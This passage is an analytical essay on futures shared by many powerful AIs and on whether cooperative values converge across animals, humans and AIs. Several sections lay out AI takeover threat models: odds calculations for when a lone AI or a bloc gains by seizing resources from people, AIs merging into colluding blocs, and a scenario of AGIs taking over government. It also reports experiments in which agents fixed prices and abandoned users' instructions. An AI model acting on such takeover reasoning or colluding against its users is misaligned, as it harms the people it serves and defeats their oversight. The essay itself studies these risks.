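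*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes in detail a world in which the workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. In an interview with Hanson, the host of The Jim Rutt Show summarised the premise as people learning to upload human minds, which quickly become the basis of civilisation. Hanson expects competition between copies to push wages close to subsistence but does not think this makes ems' lives bad. In the discussion under the reading group summary *Superintelligence 18*, he argued that poverty is very different from slavery. Ems might work long hours, but they need not feel hunger, cold or sickness, and their surroundings could be luxurious. Another commenter replied that ems would keep such comforts only if these did not distract them from work.

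Biological people would live on savings or state support. Bostrom thinks most of them could be very poor and unable to afford the medicine and technology around them. *Superintelligence 18* says this is unlikely as long as people own some capital, protect it from theft and fraud, and do not let their population grow too quickly.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, rejects the claim about wages. He expects that smart machines will always complement some human workers, who will become rich and employ others as motivational coaches and personal servants. That may describe a long transition, but Carlsmith doubts that it could last, because machines would do almost every job more efficiently than people, and a preference for human priests or poets helps only if the people with that preference still have money to spend.

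A deeper problem is that the scenario needs a government strong enough to protect the property of slow, unproductive people against huge numbers of AIs, but unable or unwilling to limit copying. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* suggested treating an AI and all its copies as one citizen with one vote and one basic income, so copying would bring no extra political power. Another replied that anyone able to enforce such a rule would amount to a singleton.

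#### An economy that stops serving people

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. In Critch's 2021 "production web" story, companies automate one role after another, including management, until they trade mostly with each other. Nobody can shut them down, and they gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general argument. It assumes that AIs improve steadily until they outcompete people in almost every role, with no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. In the United States, wages account for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments have needed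 taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities.

Competition then removes this dependence. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that do not, and income moves from wages to capital. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. Once AIs also produce and pass on most of a society's culture, an idea that is ruinous for people can survive without human followers.

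Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence from losing the means to live. Suppose people direct 90% of all spending at first and AIs direct 10%. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 25%, human spending is 81% higher after 20 years but makes up only 16% of the total. Whether people are better off depends on prices. If AIs' demand for land and energy raises the price of what people buy by 4% a year, the same goods cost 2.19 times as much after 20 years, and people can buy 18% less than before.

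The political step is disputed. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, responded by using evolutionary game theory to argue that two competing states can settle into an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the whole sequence because it includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. People form movements and countermovements, and they react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. Jedlička therefore thinks serious social conflict could come before the technology people fear.

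This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the workers, and refusing to pay taxes works because governments need the money. People would therefore have far more power to change course early than late, but the early stages may be the most comfortable. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation.

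Carlsmith suggests another solution, which is to separate work from the values that direct it. A security guard hired by a parent, for example, does the work in service of the parent's values. AIs could similarly earn money and defend property for people who could no longer do either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee work on that scale and at that speed. For people with weaker agents, small losses like those in Project Deal would also add up over millions of transactions.

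#### A plural order under shared law

Hanson thinks people should worry less about giving AIs the right values and more about sharing a good legal system with them. The blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. People could live comfortably on their investments, even in a world they found strange, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people.

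Foresight Institute adds that AIs might uphold such an order because, if every agent is small compared with the rest, each gains more from a system that lets it trade safely than from trying to overthrow it. The model is the US Constitution. Its designers tried to prevent tyranny rather than find perfect rulers, so they limited officials' powers and set institutions against each other.

The engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, including some that develop new services. Such a system could improve quickly without any one agent rewriting itself. A translation service that has a fixed budget and stops when the text is finished has little chance to accumulate power. This arrangement would weaken if customers came to prefer agents with open-ended goals.

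In this future, AIs sell services, check each other's work and join forces against aggressors. People are owners and customers who can change providers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models what happens when people cannot punish an AI that steals from them but can flee to a rival. Suppose an AI can either earn 2 units a year by trading with a community or steal 10 units once, after which everyone leaves for good. If the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing each year, honest trade is worth 20 units on average and theft is worth 10. Trade is worth more than theft whenever that chance is above 80%.

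This protection has limits. People in the model put up with a theft that costs them less than moving would, so an AI could keep taking small amounts. The threat to leave also works only if the AI earns something from trading with people, since otherwise it would lose nothing when they left.

Foresight Institute responds by citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on, because the bookkeeper who earns 20 cents an hour may already be doing the work in which people have a comparative advantage.

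Conflict could break out even if most AIs supported the law. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single agent with an incentive for confrontation would rule out a fully peaceful equilibrium. It adds that even two AIs aligned with people might fight over small differences in their goals. Courts and coalitions would therefore have to keep conflicts from spreading, as they do among people.

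The hardest problem for a tolerant order may be agents whose values help them outcompete others. Carlsmith uses the name "locusts" for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants resources to make art and one that wants them to make paperclips can agree to stop a wasteful race, because both lose by it. A locust would refuse, because it does not regard the waste as a loss. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Stopping locusts would mean limiting their growth or preventing anyone from creating them, and the power to do that could itself become tyrannical. Carlsmith finds this trade-off frightening but still thinks the best futures require some limits of this kind.

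#### One merged or colluding bloc

AIs that can inspect each other's code, or combine their goals in a new agent, might reach agreements with each other much more easily than with people, and could then stop checking each other.

If ten equally strong agents start to merge, each merger makes it riskier to stay outside, because an independent agent then faces a larger bloc and has fewer possible allies. Once six have joined, the bloc is stronger than the other four combined, and power is no longer spread among many agents. The agents could also keep their separate goals but act together in dealing with people.

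In an extreme scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AGI systems originally meant to run companies announce that they are the new government. A large minority of people accept this, a world war follows, and the side backed by the AGIs wins. The survivors lead pleasant lives with AI companions that keep them content. Meanwhile, the AGIs secretly build a robot economy that can run without people, then start using living things, including humans, as fuel and building material.

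A bloc of AI agents could also serve a few human owners. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

An AI might not benefit from joining other AIs against people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carlsmith said that when power is widely spread, an AI considering a takeover has to weigh what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. Suppose five AIs each hold 15% of all resources, people hold the other 25%, and any AI that attempts a takeover and fails loses everything. An AI that tried to seize everything alone would come out ahead on average if its chance of success were above 15%. If all five instead took the people's share and divided it equally, each would end up with only 20%, so their chance of success would have to be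 above 75% for them to come out ahead.

This does not rule out an attack, because a bloc would have better odds than a lone rebel. If people held only 5%, each AI would already have 19% and would need a 95% chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile, but people would also be much less able to resist. If the AIs feared that people would switch them off, they might accept far worse odds, because keeping the peace would no longer guarantee them their 15%.

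#### Coexistence, from mutual benefit to indifference

Most species that share the Earth neither cooperate closely nor wipe each other out. AIs and people might settle into a similar relationship without anyone designing it, provided that the AIs would lose more than they gained by fighting and could pursue their goals without disturbing most of what people need.

The relationship between AIs and people could benefit both sides. Zoologists have seen Ethiopian wolves hunting rodents among gelada monkeys and leaving the young monkeys alone, even though they would be easy prey. AIs and people could also avoid each other, as people and jellyfish mostly do. Or AIs could be as indifferent to people as people are to plankton. Greater ability does not by itself make destruction more likely, because it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier. For example, an AI that wanted more energy might find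 it easier to build a new source than to fight over an existing one.

At the first workshop, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed aiming for healthy relationships between very unequal beings, like the one between parent and child. That would be better for people than most relationships between species, but it requires the stronger side to care about the weaker one.

People could survive in all these cases without having much say. Owners feed and protect their cats, and farmers feed and house their cattle. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, so what looks like coexistence to a biologist can be the failure they warn about.

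The comparison with nature is weak evidence that powerful AIs and humans could coexist. Many pairs of species coexist because they hardly compete, and humans have destroyed many species without any hostility, by clearing the land they lived on. AIs might be harmless to humans only while they use few resources. If they used 0.1 terawatts of power and doubled that every two years, their use would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 170,000 terawatts, in roughly 41 years. They would come into conflict with farming long before then, unless they expanded into space instead.

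### What would tell these futures apart

These futures differ mainly in three assumptions. One is whether any agent or bloc can become stronger than all the others combined. Another is whether people keep something that AIs need or that the law reliably protects. The third is whether AIs find it much easier to reach agreements with each other than with people. A change in any of these could turn one future into another. For example, a plural order could become an economy that ignores people if people's property lost its protection. It could also become a single bloc if enough of its members merged.

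Some observations would already shift the odds.

| Future | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence competition | Agents earn money and pay for their own copies | Governments limit copying and can enforce the limit |
| Economy that stops serving people | Wages and household spending both shrink as shares of the economy | People without jobs gain a lasting share of AI income |
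| Plural order | Agents report each other's abuses, and users can easily change providers | One developer's lead keeps growing |
| Merged or colluding bloc | Agents from rival developers cooperate against their users | Such agents expose collusion even when it would pay them |
| Ecological coexistence | AI growth relies on resources that people do not use | Data centres push up the price of land, water or power |

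In 2026, agents at Anthropic already work many more hours than employees do, which fits the first steps of gradual disempowerment. This is weak evidence for the later steps, because people still own the agents and direct the work. Rising wages would not be strong evidence against the scenario, since its own simple model predicts wages to rise at first.

Signs of collusion are clearer. In Anthropic's experiments, agents in a market fixed prices, and a contest between programming agents led some to call truces and abandon their users' instructions. But programming agents in other runs asked a human to step in, which is closer to what a world with many powerful AIs needs. These agents all ran on the same model, so their truces are weak evidence about whether rival developers' agents would form a bloc.

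## Which values recur across species

Several of these futures go well for people only if powerful agents care about weaker ones. Animals, including people, are the only beings known to have acquired values without a designer. If very different animals have come to value the same things, other kinds of mind might too.

Counting the species that share a trait is a poor way to test whether it would evolve again elsewhere. Mothers nurse their young in all of the more than 6,000 species of mammal, but nursing is a homology, meaning that these species inherited it from one ancestor. They are therefore evidence of a single origin, which may have depended on an accident. Wings are convergent, meaning that insects, birds and bats evolved them separately, which is better evidence that animals on another planet with air might also fly.

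Many traits are partly inherited from a common ancestor and partly evolved separately. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but the wings of both evolved from front legs inherited from a common ancestor. In the same way, two lineages could separately evolve devotion to a mate from brain circuits that both inherited.

### The emotions that mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They suggest the mammalian values as a starting point for AI systems that learn what people want by observing them.

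The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

| System | What it does | Main brain areas |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration, such as the search for food or shelter | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Directs attack at a particular threat | Amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
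| FEAR | Makes the animal freeze, then flee | Other parts of the same three areas |
| LUST | Drives courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
| CARE | Produces tenderness, above all towards offspring | Hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes distress at separation | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Drives mock fighting and helps young animals bond | Midline thalamus, though less precisely located |

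Most of these areas lie deep in the brain, beneath the neocortex, the outer layer that is especially large in people.

Sarma and Hay think people built much of what they now call values by applying human thought to mammalian emotions over a long history, so they do not claim that human values are simply mammalian ones. They also suggest that some conflicts between cultures are shallower than they look. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both.

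The example works because the two friends want different things. Two animals that want the same territory have the same value but cannot both satisfy it. The shared systems also don't determine whom an animal cares for. A lioness is devoted to her cubs, but a male that takes over a pride often kills the previous male's cubs, even though he and the lioness both have the circuits for CARE.

### The evidence from brain stimulation

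The main evidence for the seven systems comes from passing a weak electric current through small areas of the brain. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences* (Panksepp, 2011) reports that stimulating the FEAR circuits produces similar fear responses in rats, cats and primates. Animals will also work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. In early experiments described in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, Panksepp used stimulation to produce two kinds of attack in rats. The rats worked to stop the current that made them attack another rat angrily, but to get more of the current that made them quietly bite a mouse.

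Panksepp adds that animals continue to show all the basic emotional behaviours, even play, after surgeons remove the neocortex early in life. Electrical stimulation rewards or punishes an animal with the least current in the lower parts of the brain. People report strong feelings when surgeons stimulate comparable areas, and their descriptions generally match how animals behave. Panksepp concludes that the feelings themselves arise in these old, deep circuits and that all mammals have them.

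Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues reviewed much of the same research in *Of Mice and Men* and found the results far less consistent. They cite the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein, who reported in 1973 that electrodes in what seemed to be the same place often produced different behaviour in different animals. Electrodes in very different places could also produce the same behaviour in one animal, and many animals showed no specific response. In people, stimulation could produce pleasant or unpleasant feelings, but Barrett and colleagues found little support for seven separate feelings. Sometimes it made patients laugh without feeling pleasure.

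They also object that nobody had worked out a circuit for PLAY and that RAGE covered behaviours too varied to form one category. They accept that mammals have specific circuits for the behaviours grouped under CARE and LUST, but doubt that each circuit comes with a distinct feeling.

Panksepp, in *Additional Corrections for Barrett et al. (2007)*, replied that Barrett et al. had misrepresented his views and that the neurological evidence favoured the view that several emotions are inherited. The dispute continues. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls rejects the idea of a few basic emotions and classifies emotions partly by the rewards and punishments that produce them. According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux prefers to speak of "survival circuits" in other species and to keep the word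 "emotion" for people.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats an emotion as a state that combines many kinds of information about a situation, such as a nearby predator, and coordinates many responses to it. The paper sets aside what animals consciously feel. In vertebrates, much of this coordination happens in the periaqueductal grey, a region in the midbrain. Different parts of it help produce active defence with a faster heartbeat and freezing with a slower one. Adolphs finds the clearest similarities across species in defence and aggression, but says the details of mating and parental behaviour vary enormously.

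Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept that mammals share many circuits for survival and social behaviour. If Barrett and colleagues are right, however, people may have inherited something closer to a set of behaviours plus a general sense of pleasant and unpleasant. Human thought and culture would have contributed more to love and grief than Sarma and Hay's scheme suggests. In either case, mammals share these circuits mostly because they inherited them from a common ancestor. The circuits help explain why people can understand a dog, but they are weak evidence that a mind with no mammalian ancestors would value the same things.

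### Social life that evolved separately

Birds are a better test of whether values converge, because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago and probably gave its young little care. Both lineages later evolved long and demanding parental care, and many species in both form lasting bonds. Devotion to offspring is therefore a good candidate for a value that evolves independently in animals that have few, helpless young.

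About nine in ten bird species form pairs, but fewer than one in ten mammal species do. This difference follows from how they raise their young, since a male bird can warm eggs and bring food but a male mammal cannot nurse. Animals that care for their young can also behave in ways that people would find appalling. In Nazca boobies, a seabird, the older of two chicks normally pushes its sibling out of the nest, and the parents let it die.

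The convergence between birds and mammals is also only partial, like that between bird and bat wings. Adolphs notes that most vertebrates probably share the brain's main reward pathway, and that one theory links birdsong to this pathway. Evolution often builds new behaviour from existing parts, so birds and mammals may have developed similar bonds partly because their brains were already similar.

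Octopuses are a more distant comparison, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago. A large octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a ferret, and many of them are spread through its body. It inflates itself when threatened, much as a frightened mammal's fur stands on end. If the danger is close, it squirts ink and escapes. If the danger is distant, it may camouflage itself, as a mouse may freeze. Adolphs sees a similar organisation in how the octopus controls its skin, with the brain condensing a complex scene into a simple summary and using that summary to coordinate millions of colour cells.

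Something like fear therefore seems to have evolved at least twice, which makes sense because almost every animal has predators. But octopuses are mostly solitary. A mother usually guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, so her young never know a parent. Octopuses are good evidence that intelligence can evolve without lasting relationships.

Social insects show the opposite combination, close cooperation with very small brains. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained much of it with a simple rule. Evolution favours helping a relative if

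*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For a full brother or sister in most animals, *r* is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For a first cousin, *r* is 1/8, so it has to be more than eight times the cost.

The same rule can favour cruelty. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her worker daughters are half-sisters. Because bees inherit genes in an unusual way, a worker is related by 1/2 to her own sons, 1/4 to the queen's sons and only 1/8 to a half-sister's sons. Selection therefore favours workers that lay eggs when they can but eat other workers' eggs, and the hive's harmony depends partly on this policing.

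Cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, cooperate with other species. They eat parasites from the skin of larger "client" fish, but they prefer the clients' protective mucus. A client that loses mucus may chase the cleaner or go to another one, and cleaners eat less mucus when other clients are watching. This resembles indirect reciprocity among strangers, and it works without kinship or lasting affection.

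Cooperation has clearly evolved many times, but for different reasons. A bird may feed its chick because it is attached to it, in which case it would keep doing so without outside pressure. A cleaner wrasse may avoid eating its clients' mucus only because they can leave, and might start eating it if they no longer could.

### Monkeys and unequal rewards

Researchers have tested whether animals value fairness for its own sake. In a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, pairs of capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for food. When both monkeys received cucumber, they usually accepted it. When one received a grape for the same token, the other often refused to trade or rejected its cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal took this as a sign that capuchins object to receiving less than a partner. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later reports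 of similar behaviour in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

A monkey might also reject cucumber only because it saw a grape and hoped to get it. To separate these explanations, researchers in some studies displayed the better food without giving it to a partner, for example by putting it in an empty cage.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The table converts their results into odds of refusal, where 1 means the condition made no difference.

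| Comparison | Change in odds of refusal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, compared with all other conditions | 1.29 times | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, compared with no better food | 1.67 times | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, compared with better food only on show | 1.00 times | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last row is the most important. Once the animals had seen better food, they were no more likely to refuse their own when a partner received it, so disappointment could explain the refusals. The interval still allows for a moderate effect of unfairness. An effect in one species could also disappear in an average over 18, although Ritov and colleagues found no significant effect in capuchins or chimpanzees alone.

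The individual studies were small, and their results often conflicted. The data from the original capuchin experiment came from five animals. Two later studies with six and seven capuchins found no effect, while one with 13 did find an effect. Brosnan and colleagues reported an effect in a group of 20 chimpanzees, but not in a later study of 24.

Parrots are especially relevant to convergence because many are intelligent and form lasting pairs. *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* and *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* report no evidence of inequity aversion in five species altogether. In these tests, at least, close bonds did not come with an objection to unequal rewards.

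Ritov and colleagues left out some relevant evidence. They could not obtain data from seven eligible studies, only one of which had reported a positive result. They also excluded experiments in which animals worked together, as well as all studies of dogs, which usually measured how long a dog kept obeying commands. Many of the dog studies reported an effect.

The standard test may also be a poor measure of fairness. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that a monkey that throws away its cucumber makes the outcome more unequal, because its partner keeps the grape. Experiments with people often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can remove any inequality by refusing, which leaves both with nothing. Children as young as four, in every culture studied so far, will give something up to refuse a split that leaves them with less, but there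 is not yet equally clear evidence that other animals do the same.

### Rats that free other rats

The evidence on helping is stronger, though its interpretation is also disputed. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put one rat in a narrow tube with a door that a second rat could open from outside. Free rats learned to release their trapped cagemates. In a test described in *Why help others?*, rats could open a container holding a trapped cagemate or one holding food, and most freed the cagemate first. Rats that had been trapped themselves were quicker to help.

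A rat may free a trapped rat because the other's distress upsets it and it wants to relieve that distress, or because it likes company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first trained rats to open the door of a tube, so that differences in learning would matter less. The rats opened the door more often and more quickly when a cagemate was inside than when the tube was empty. This confirms that rats release each other, but it fits both explanations.

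Later experiments challenged the assumption that the trapped rat was suffering. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* found that rats and hamsters may even enjoy entering the tubes, and it cites an earlier experiment in which rats that had once been confined in a tube learned to press a bar to get back in. If the trapped rat is not distressed, the rat that opens the door may not be rescuing it.

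Water is a better test because rats dislike being soaked. In one experiment described in *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, rats pulled a chain to let a soaked rat escape into a separate dry chamber. They did this although they could not join the rat they had freed, which is hard to explain as a wish for company. But the review also describes rats that had learned to free cagemates and then kept opening empty tubes, so some apparent rescues may be habit. Prairie voles seem to respond more closely to need, since they opened a door less often for dry voles than for soaked ones.

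Some rodents will probably help another animal even when they get no contact in return, but early experiments were probably weaker evidence of empathy than first reported. *Animal empathy reconsidered* notes that rats and people share some of the relevant brain circuits, so both may well have inherited helping behaviour from a common ancestor. Some desert ants also dig out nestmates trapped in sand, but leave strangers buried. Ants and mammals evolved social life separately, so their rescue behaviour is convergent, but it is little evidence about whether ants feel anything like concern.

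### Seven rules in 60 societies

People add explicit moral rules to whatever they inherited. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they use game theory to identify seven. These include helping relatives, which follows from Hamilton's rule, and returning favours, which makes sense when partners meet again. Others reduce the harm from conflict. For example, two rivals can avoid a fight if the weaker defers to the stronger or if whoever had the disputed object first keeps it.

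Curry and colleagues predicted that every society would consider all seven behaviours good. They searched an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies, chosen to represent different regions of the world. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, and 761 of the paragraphs showed whether people approved of at least one of the behaviours. Some covered more than one behaviour, which gave 962 observations.

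| Rule | Observations of approval | Observations of disapproval | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 214 | 0 | 47 of 60 |
| Help your group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Return favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Be brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respect superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respect others' property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

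The one exception came from the Chuuk people of the Pacific, who admired open theft as a sign of fearlessness. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also approved of respecting property.

This is strong evidence against the view that moral rules vary without limit. It is weaker evidence that all 60 societies accept all seven rules, because the archive often contained no evidence about a particular rule. On average, Curry and colleagues found evidence for 4.4 of the seven in each society. They think fuller records would have revealed more, and societies with more text did show more rules. However, the reported correlation was 0.43, so the amount of text accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the number of rules found.

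The evidence for fairness is the weakest. Even if 28% of the world's societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine societies would include none of them about one time in 20. The people classifying the paragraphs also agreed poorly about this rule at first. Two of the study's authors counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, while a third person, who did not know the hypothesis, included ordinary sharing. They resolved the differences by discussion.

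The study measured whether societies approved of a rule, not how strongly they held it or whether they followed it. A mention of "property rights" was enough to count as approval. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with family above the group in some and below it in others. Such rankings can matter more than the list of rules, because moral disagreements are often about which of two good things should take priority.

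In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom welcomed the data but doubted the theory. Bloom asked what could refute it, since some utilitarians deny that relatives deserve special treatment and anarchists reject deference to superiors. The theory allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it conflicts with a larger one, which makes counterexamples easier to explain away. Bloom also argued that cooperation cannot explain why people see cooperating as a duty rather than just something pleasant. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of right and wrong.

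Bloom also objects that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care about how others treat the dead and about sexual behaviour. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues tested seven rules they had chosen in advance, so their result cannot show that morality consists only of those rules.

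The seven rules are also less gentle than the word "cooperation" suggests. A society could follow all of them and still treat outsiders terribly. The study counted revenge as a form of reciprocity, and going to war for one's group as a form of helping it. Its definition of respecting property required people not to steal "from your group at least".

The 60 societies are not independent tests of whether values converge across species, because their members are all human, with the same evolved emotions and a long history of contact. Their agreement shows that human nature or human circumstances favour these rules, but not whether another intelligent species would adopt them.

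### Whether intelligent aliens would share them

*Alien Axiology*, an online essay, argues that some values would recur across species. (Axiology is the study of value.) Eyes evolved independently many times because seeing is useful almost everywhere, and the essay argues that cooperation is just as useful, since species tend to become more social as they grow more intelligent and spread into more environments. Intelligent animals also cooperate across species, as when people and dolphins play together.

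The essay also gives a strategic reason for aliens to be peaceful. A species that conquers weaker ones may one day meet a stronger species and be conquered itself. If there is always someone stronger, restraint is the safest policy for everyone. An aggressive species that failed to understand this would eventually lose to more intelligent opponents.

The essay's biological argument is hasty. The essay predicts that most intelligent aliens would walk upright like people, but octopuses and crows evolved to be clever with very different bodies. Octopuses, which are mostly solitary, are also evidence against the claim that intelligence leads to sociability. Intelligent mammals and birds are often social, but that may be because living in groups helped make them intelligent.

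The strategic part depends on whether restraint changes how a stronger species behaves. Suppose conquering a neighbour is worth 10 to an alien species, and being conquered later would be a loss of 1,000. Restraint is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of later conquest by more than 1 percentage point. It could if stronger species learn about past conduct and reward peaceful neighbours. But if they never find out, or would attack regardless, the species gains nothing from restraint. The essay's appeal to an infinite universe does not settle this, because a stronger species matters only if it can reach the weaker one.

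Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that aliens had an instrumental reason to keep the peace. They would be like the cleaner wrasse, which behaves well while others can see it and respond. Aliens that valued other species intrinsically would also be kind to species that nobody stronger was protecting.

The theory of Curry and colleagues gives a stronger reason to expect convergence because it starts from problems that are not unique to humans. Any species whose members have relatives, meet repeatedly and compete for scarce things will face most of them. Many animals respect prior possession or use displays to settle fights without serious injury, which supports the idea that the same solutions evolve repeatedly.

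Game theory often allows several solutions, and some are harsh. Two equally powerful rivals may divide a resource equally, but if one is stronger, it may get a larger share. An intelligent species might therefore consider it fair for the strong to take nearly everything. Other solutions depend on how a species reproduces. A species that laid a million eggs and lost almost all of them would have little reason to value each child highly.

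In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to that of people. But he did not expect its conscience to approve of the same things as a human one. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

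In another comment on the work of Curry and colleagues, the economist Herbert Gintis points out that other animals largely inherit the rules of their societies, but people can change theirs. This difference might weaken Darwin's conclusion, since intelligent bees could come to question killing their brothers, much as people have come to question revenge. But the bees would still need some reason to change, and they would judge the alternatives with feelings that evolved in a hive.

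The case for convergence is strongest for rules between partners who can help or harm each other, and for care of the young where the young are few and need it. It is much weaker for kindness towards those who can neither help nor harm. Humans, for example, have driven many species to extinction. *Alien Axiology* sets these cases aside on the grounds that people mostly did so unintentionally, but the species still died out.

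## Whether cooperation among AIs would yield values that include people

AI agents can cooperate when they meet repeatedly, know each other's records or can inspect each other's code. Some people hope that this would do part of the work of alignment. AIs that had to cooperate to succeed might develop values much like human ones, even if their developers had failed to instil them. The argument has four steps:

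1. Under competition, agents that cooperate do better than agents that don't.
2. Working out when to cooperate takes effort, so minds store the results as values, such as honesty and loyalty.
3. AIs face the same problems of cooperation as people, so they will store similar values.
4. AIs with similar values will treat people well.

Millidge argues for the first two steps and thinks the third is plausible. The talk includes no argument for the fourth, and in the discussion afterwards Millidge accepted that AIs might cooperate without including people.

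### When competition rewards cooperation

Cooperators did well in the two-player tournaments described earlier and badly in large anonymous groups, so the first step depends on the rules of the competition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* gives two examples from automated markets.

In high-frequency trading, the program that reacts first to a price change makes the profit, so firms spend heavily on speed. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The race creates no extra profit for the firms to share, but a firm that spent less on speed would lose business to the others, and no firm can punish a rival for being fast.

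In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and others, pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Both these programs and the trading programs in the speed race competed for profit, but only the pricing programs could punish a rival for not cooperating. The rules of a market can also remove the problem. The speed race would end if exchanges processed orders in frequent batches instead of continuously.

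### Six conditions for cooperative values

Millidge names six conditions under which competition tends to produce cooperative values, and doubts that advanced AIs would meet all of them.

The agents need roughly equal power, so that the others can band together against a bully. Millidge defends envy because it makes agents resist a rival that is pulling far ahead. Whether AIs would stay roughly equal depends on how a small lead grows. An AI that got far enough ahead would no longer need to cooperate, so competition would not improve its values.

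There must also be gains from trade. Millidge worries that an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples would have less to offer each other than two people, who want many things at different times. But these AIs could still trade things that help them reach their goals. If one were better at mining and the other at running factories, both would get more of what they wanted by specialising. The gains disappear completely only when the goals are directly opposed, as when one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants none to exist.

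Many human values exist because people need to deter cheating. AIs might be so good at reading each other's internal states that cheating became impossible. They would then cooperate very well, but would no longer need to value honesty. Millidge thinks this might be good. It could be bad for people, since an AI that was honest only because other AIs could detect its lies might lie to anyone who could not read its internal states.

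AIs should find it easier than people do to remember how others have behaved and to track reputations, provided that they cannot change their names. Without reliable identities, each meeting is in effect the only one, and an AI can gain by cheating. Millidge notes that people sometimes escape the consequences of bad conduct because others have forgotten it 60 years later. AIs with complete records would not forget, but they would also lose one of the ways old feuds end.

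AIs should also communicate far better than people, particularly if they can exchange internal states. Poor communication would make large-scale cooperation difficult, though small groups can sometimes cooperate anyway. Calvano's pricing programs, for example, learned to cooperate without exchanging any messages.

The sixth condition is limited computing power. Millidge sees rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts, because thieves usually suffer for stealing and remembering the rule takes less computation than working out the consequences each time. An AI that could calculate every case might still cooperate, but only because it had concluded that cheating would not yet benefit it, and perhaps never would.

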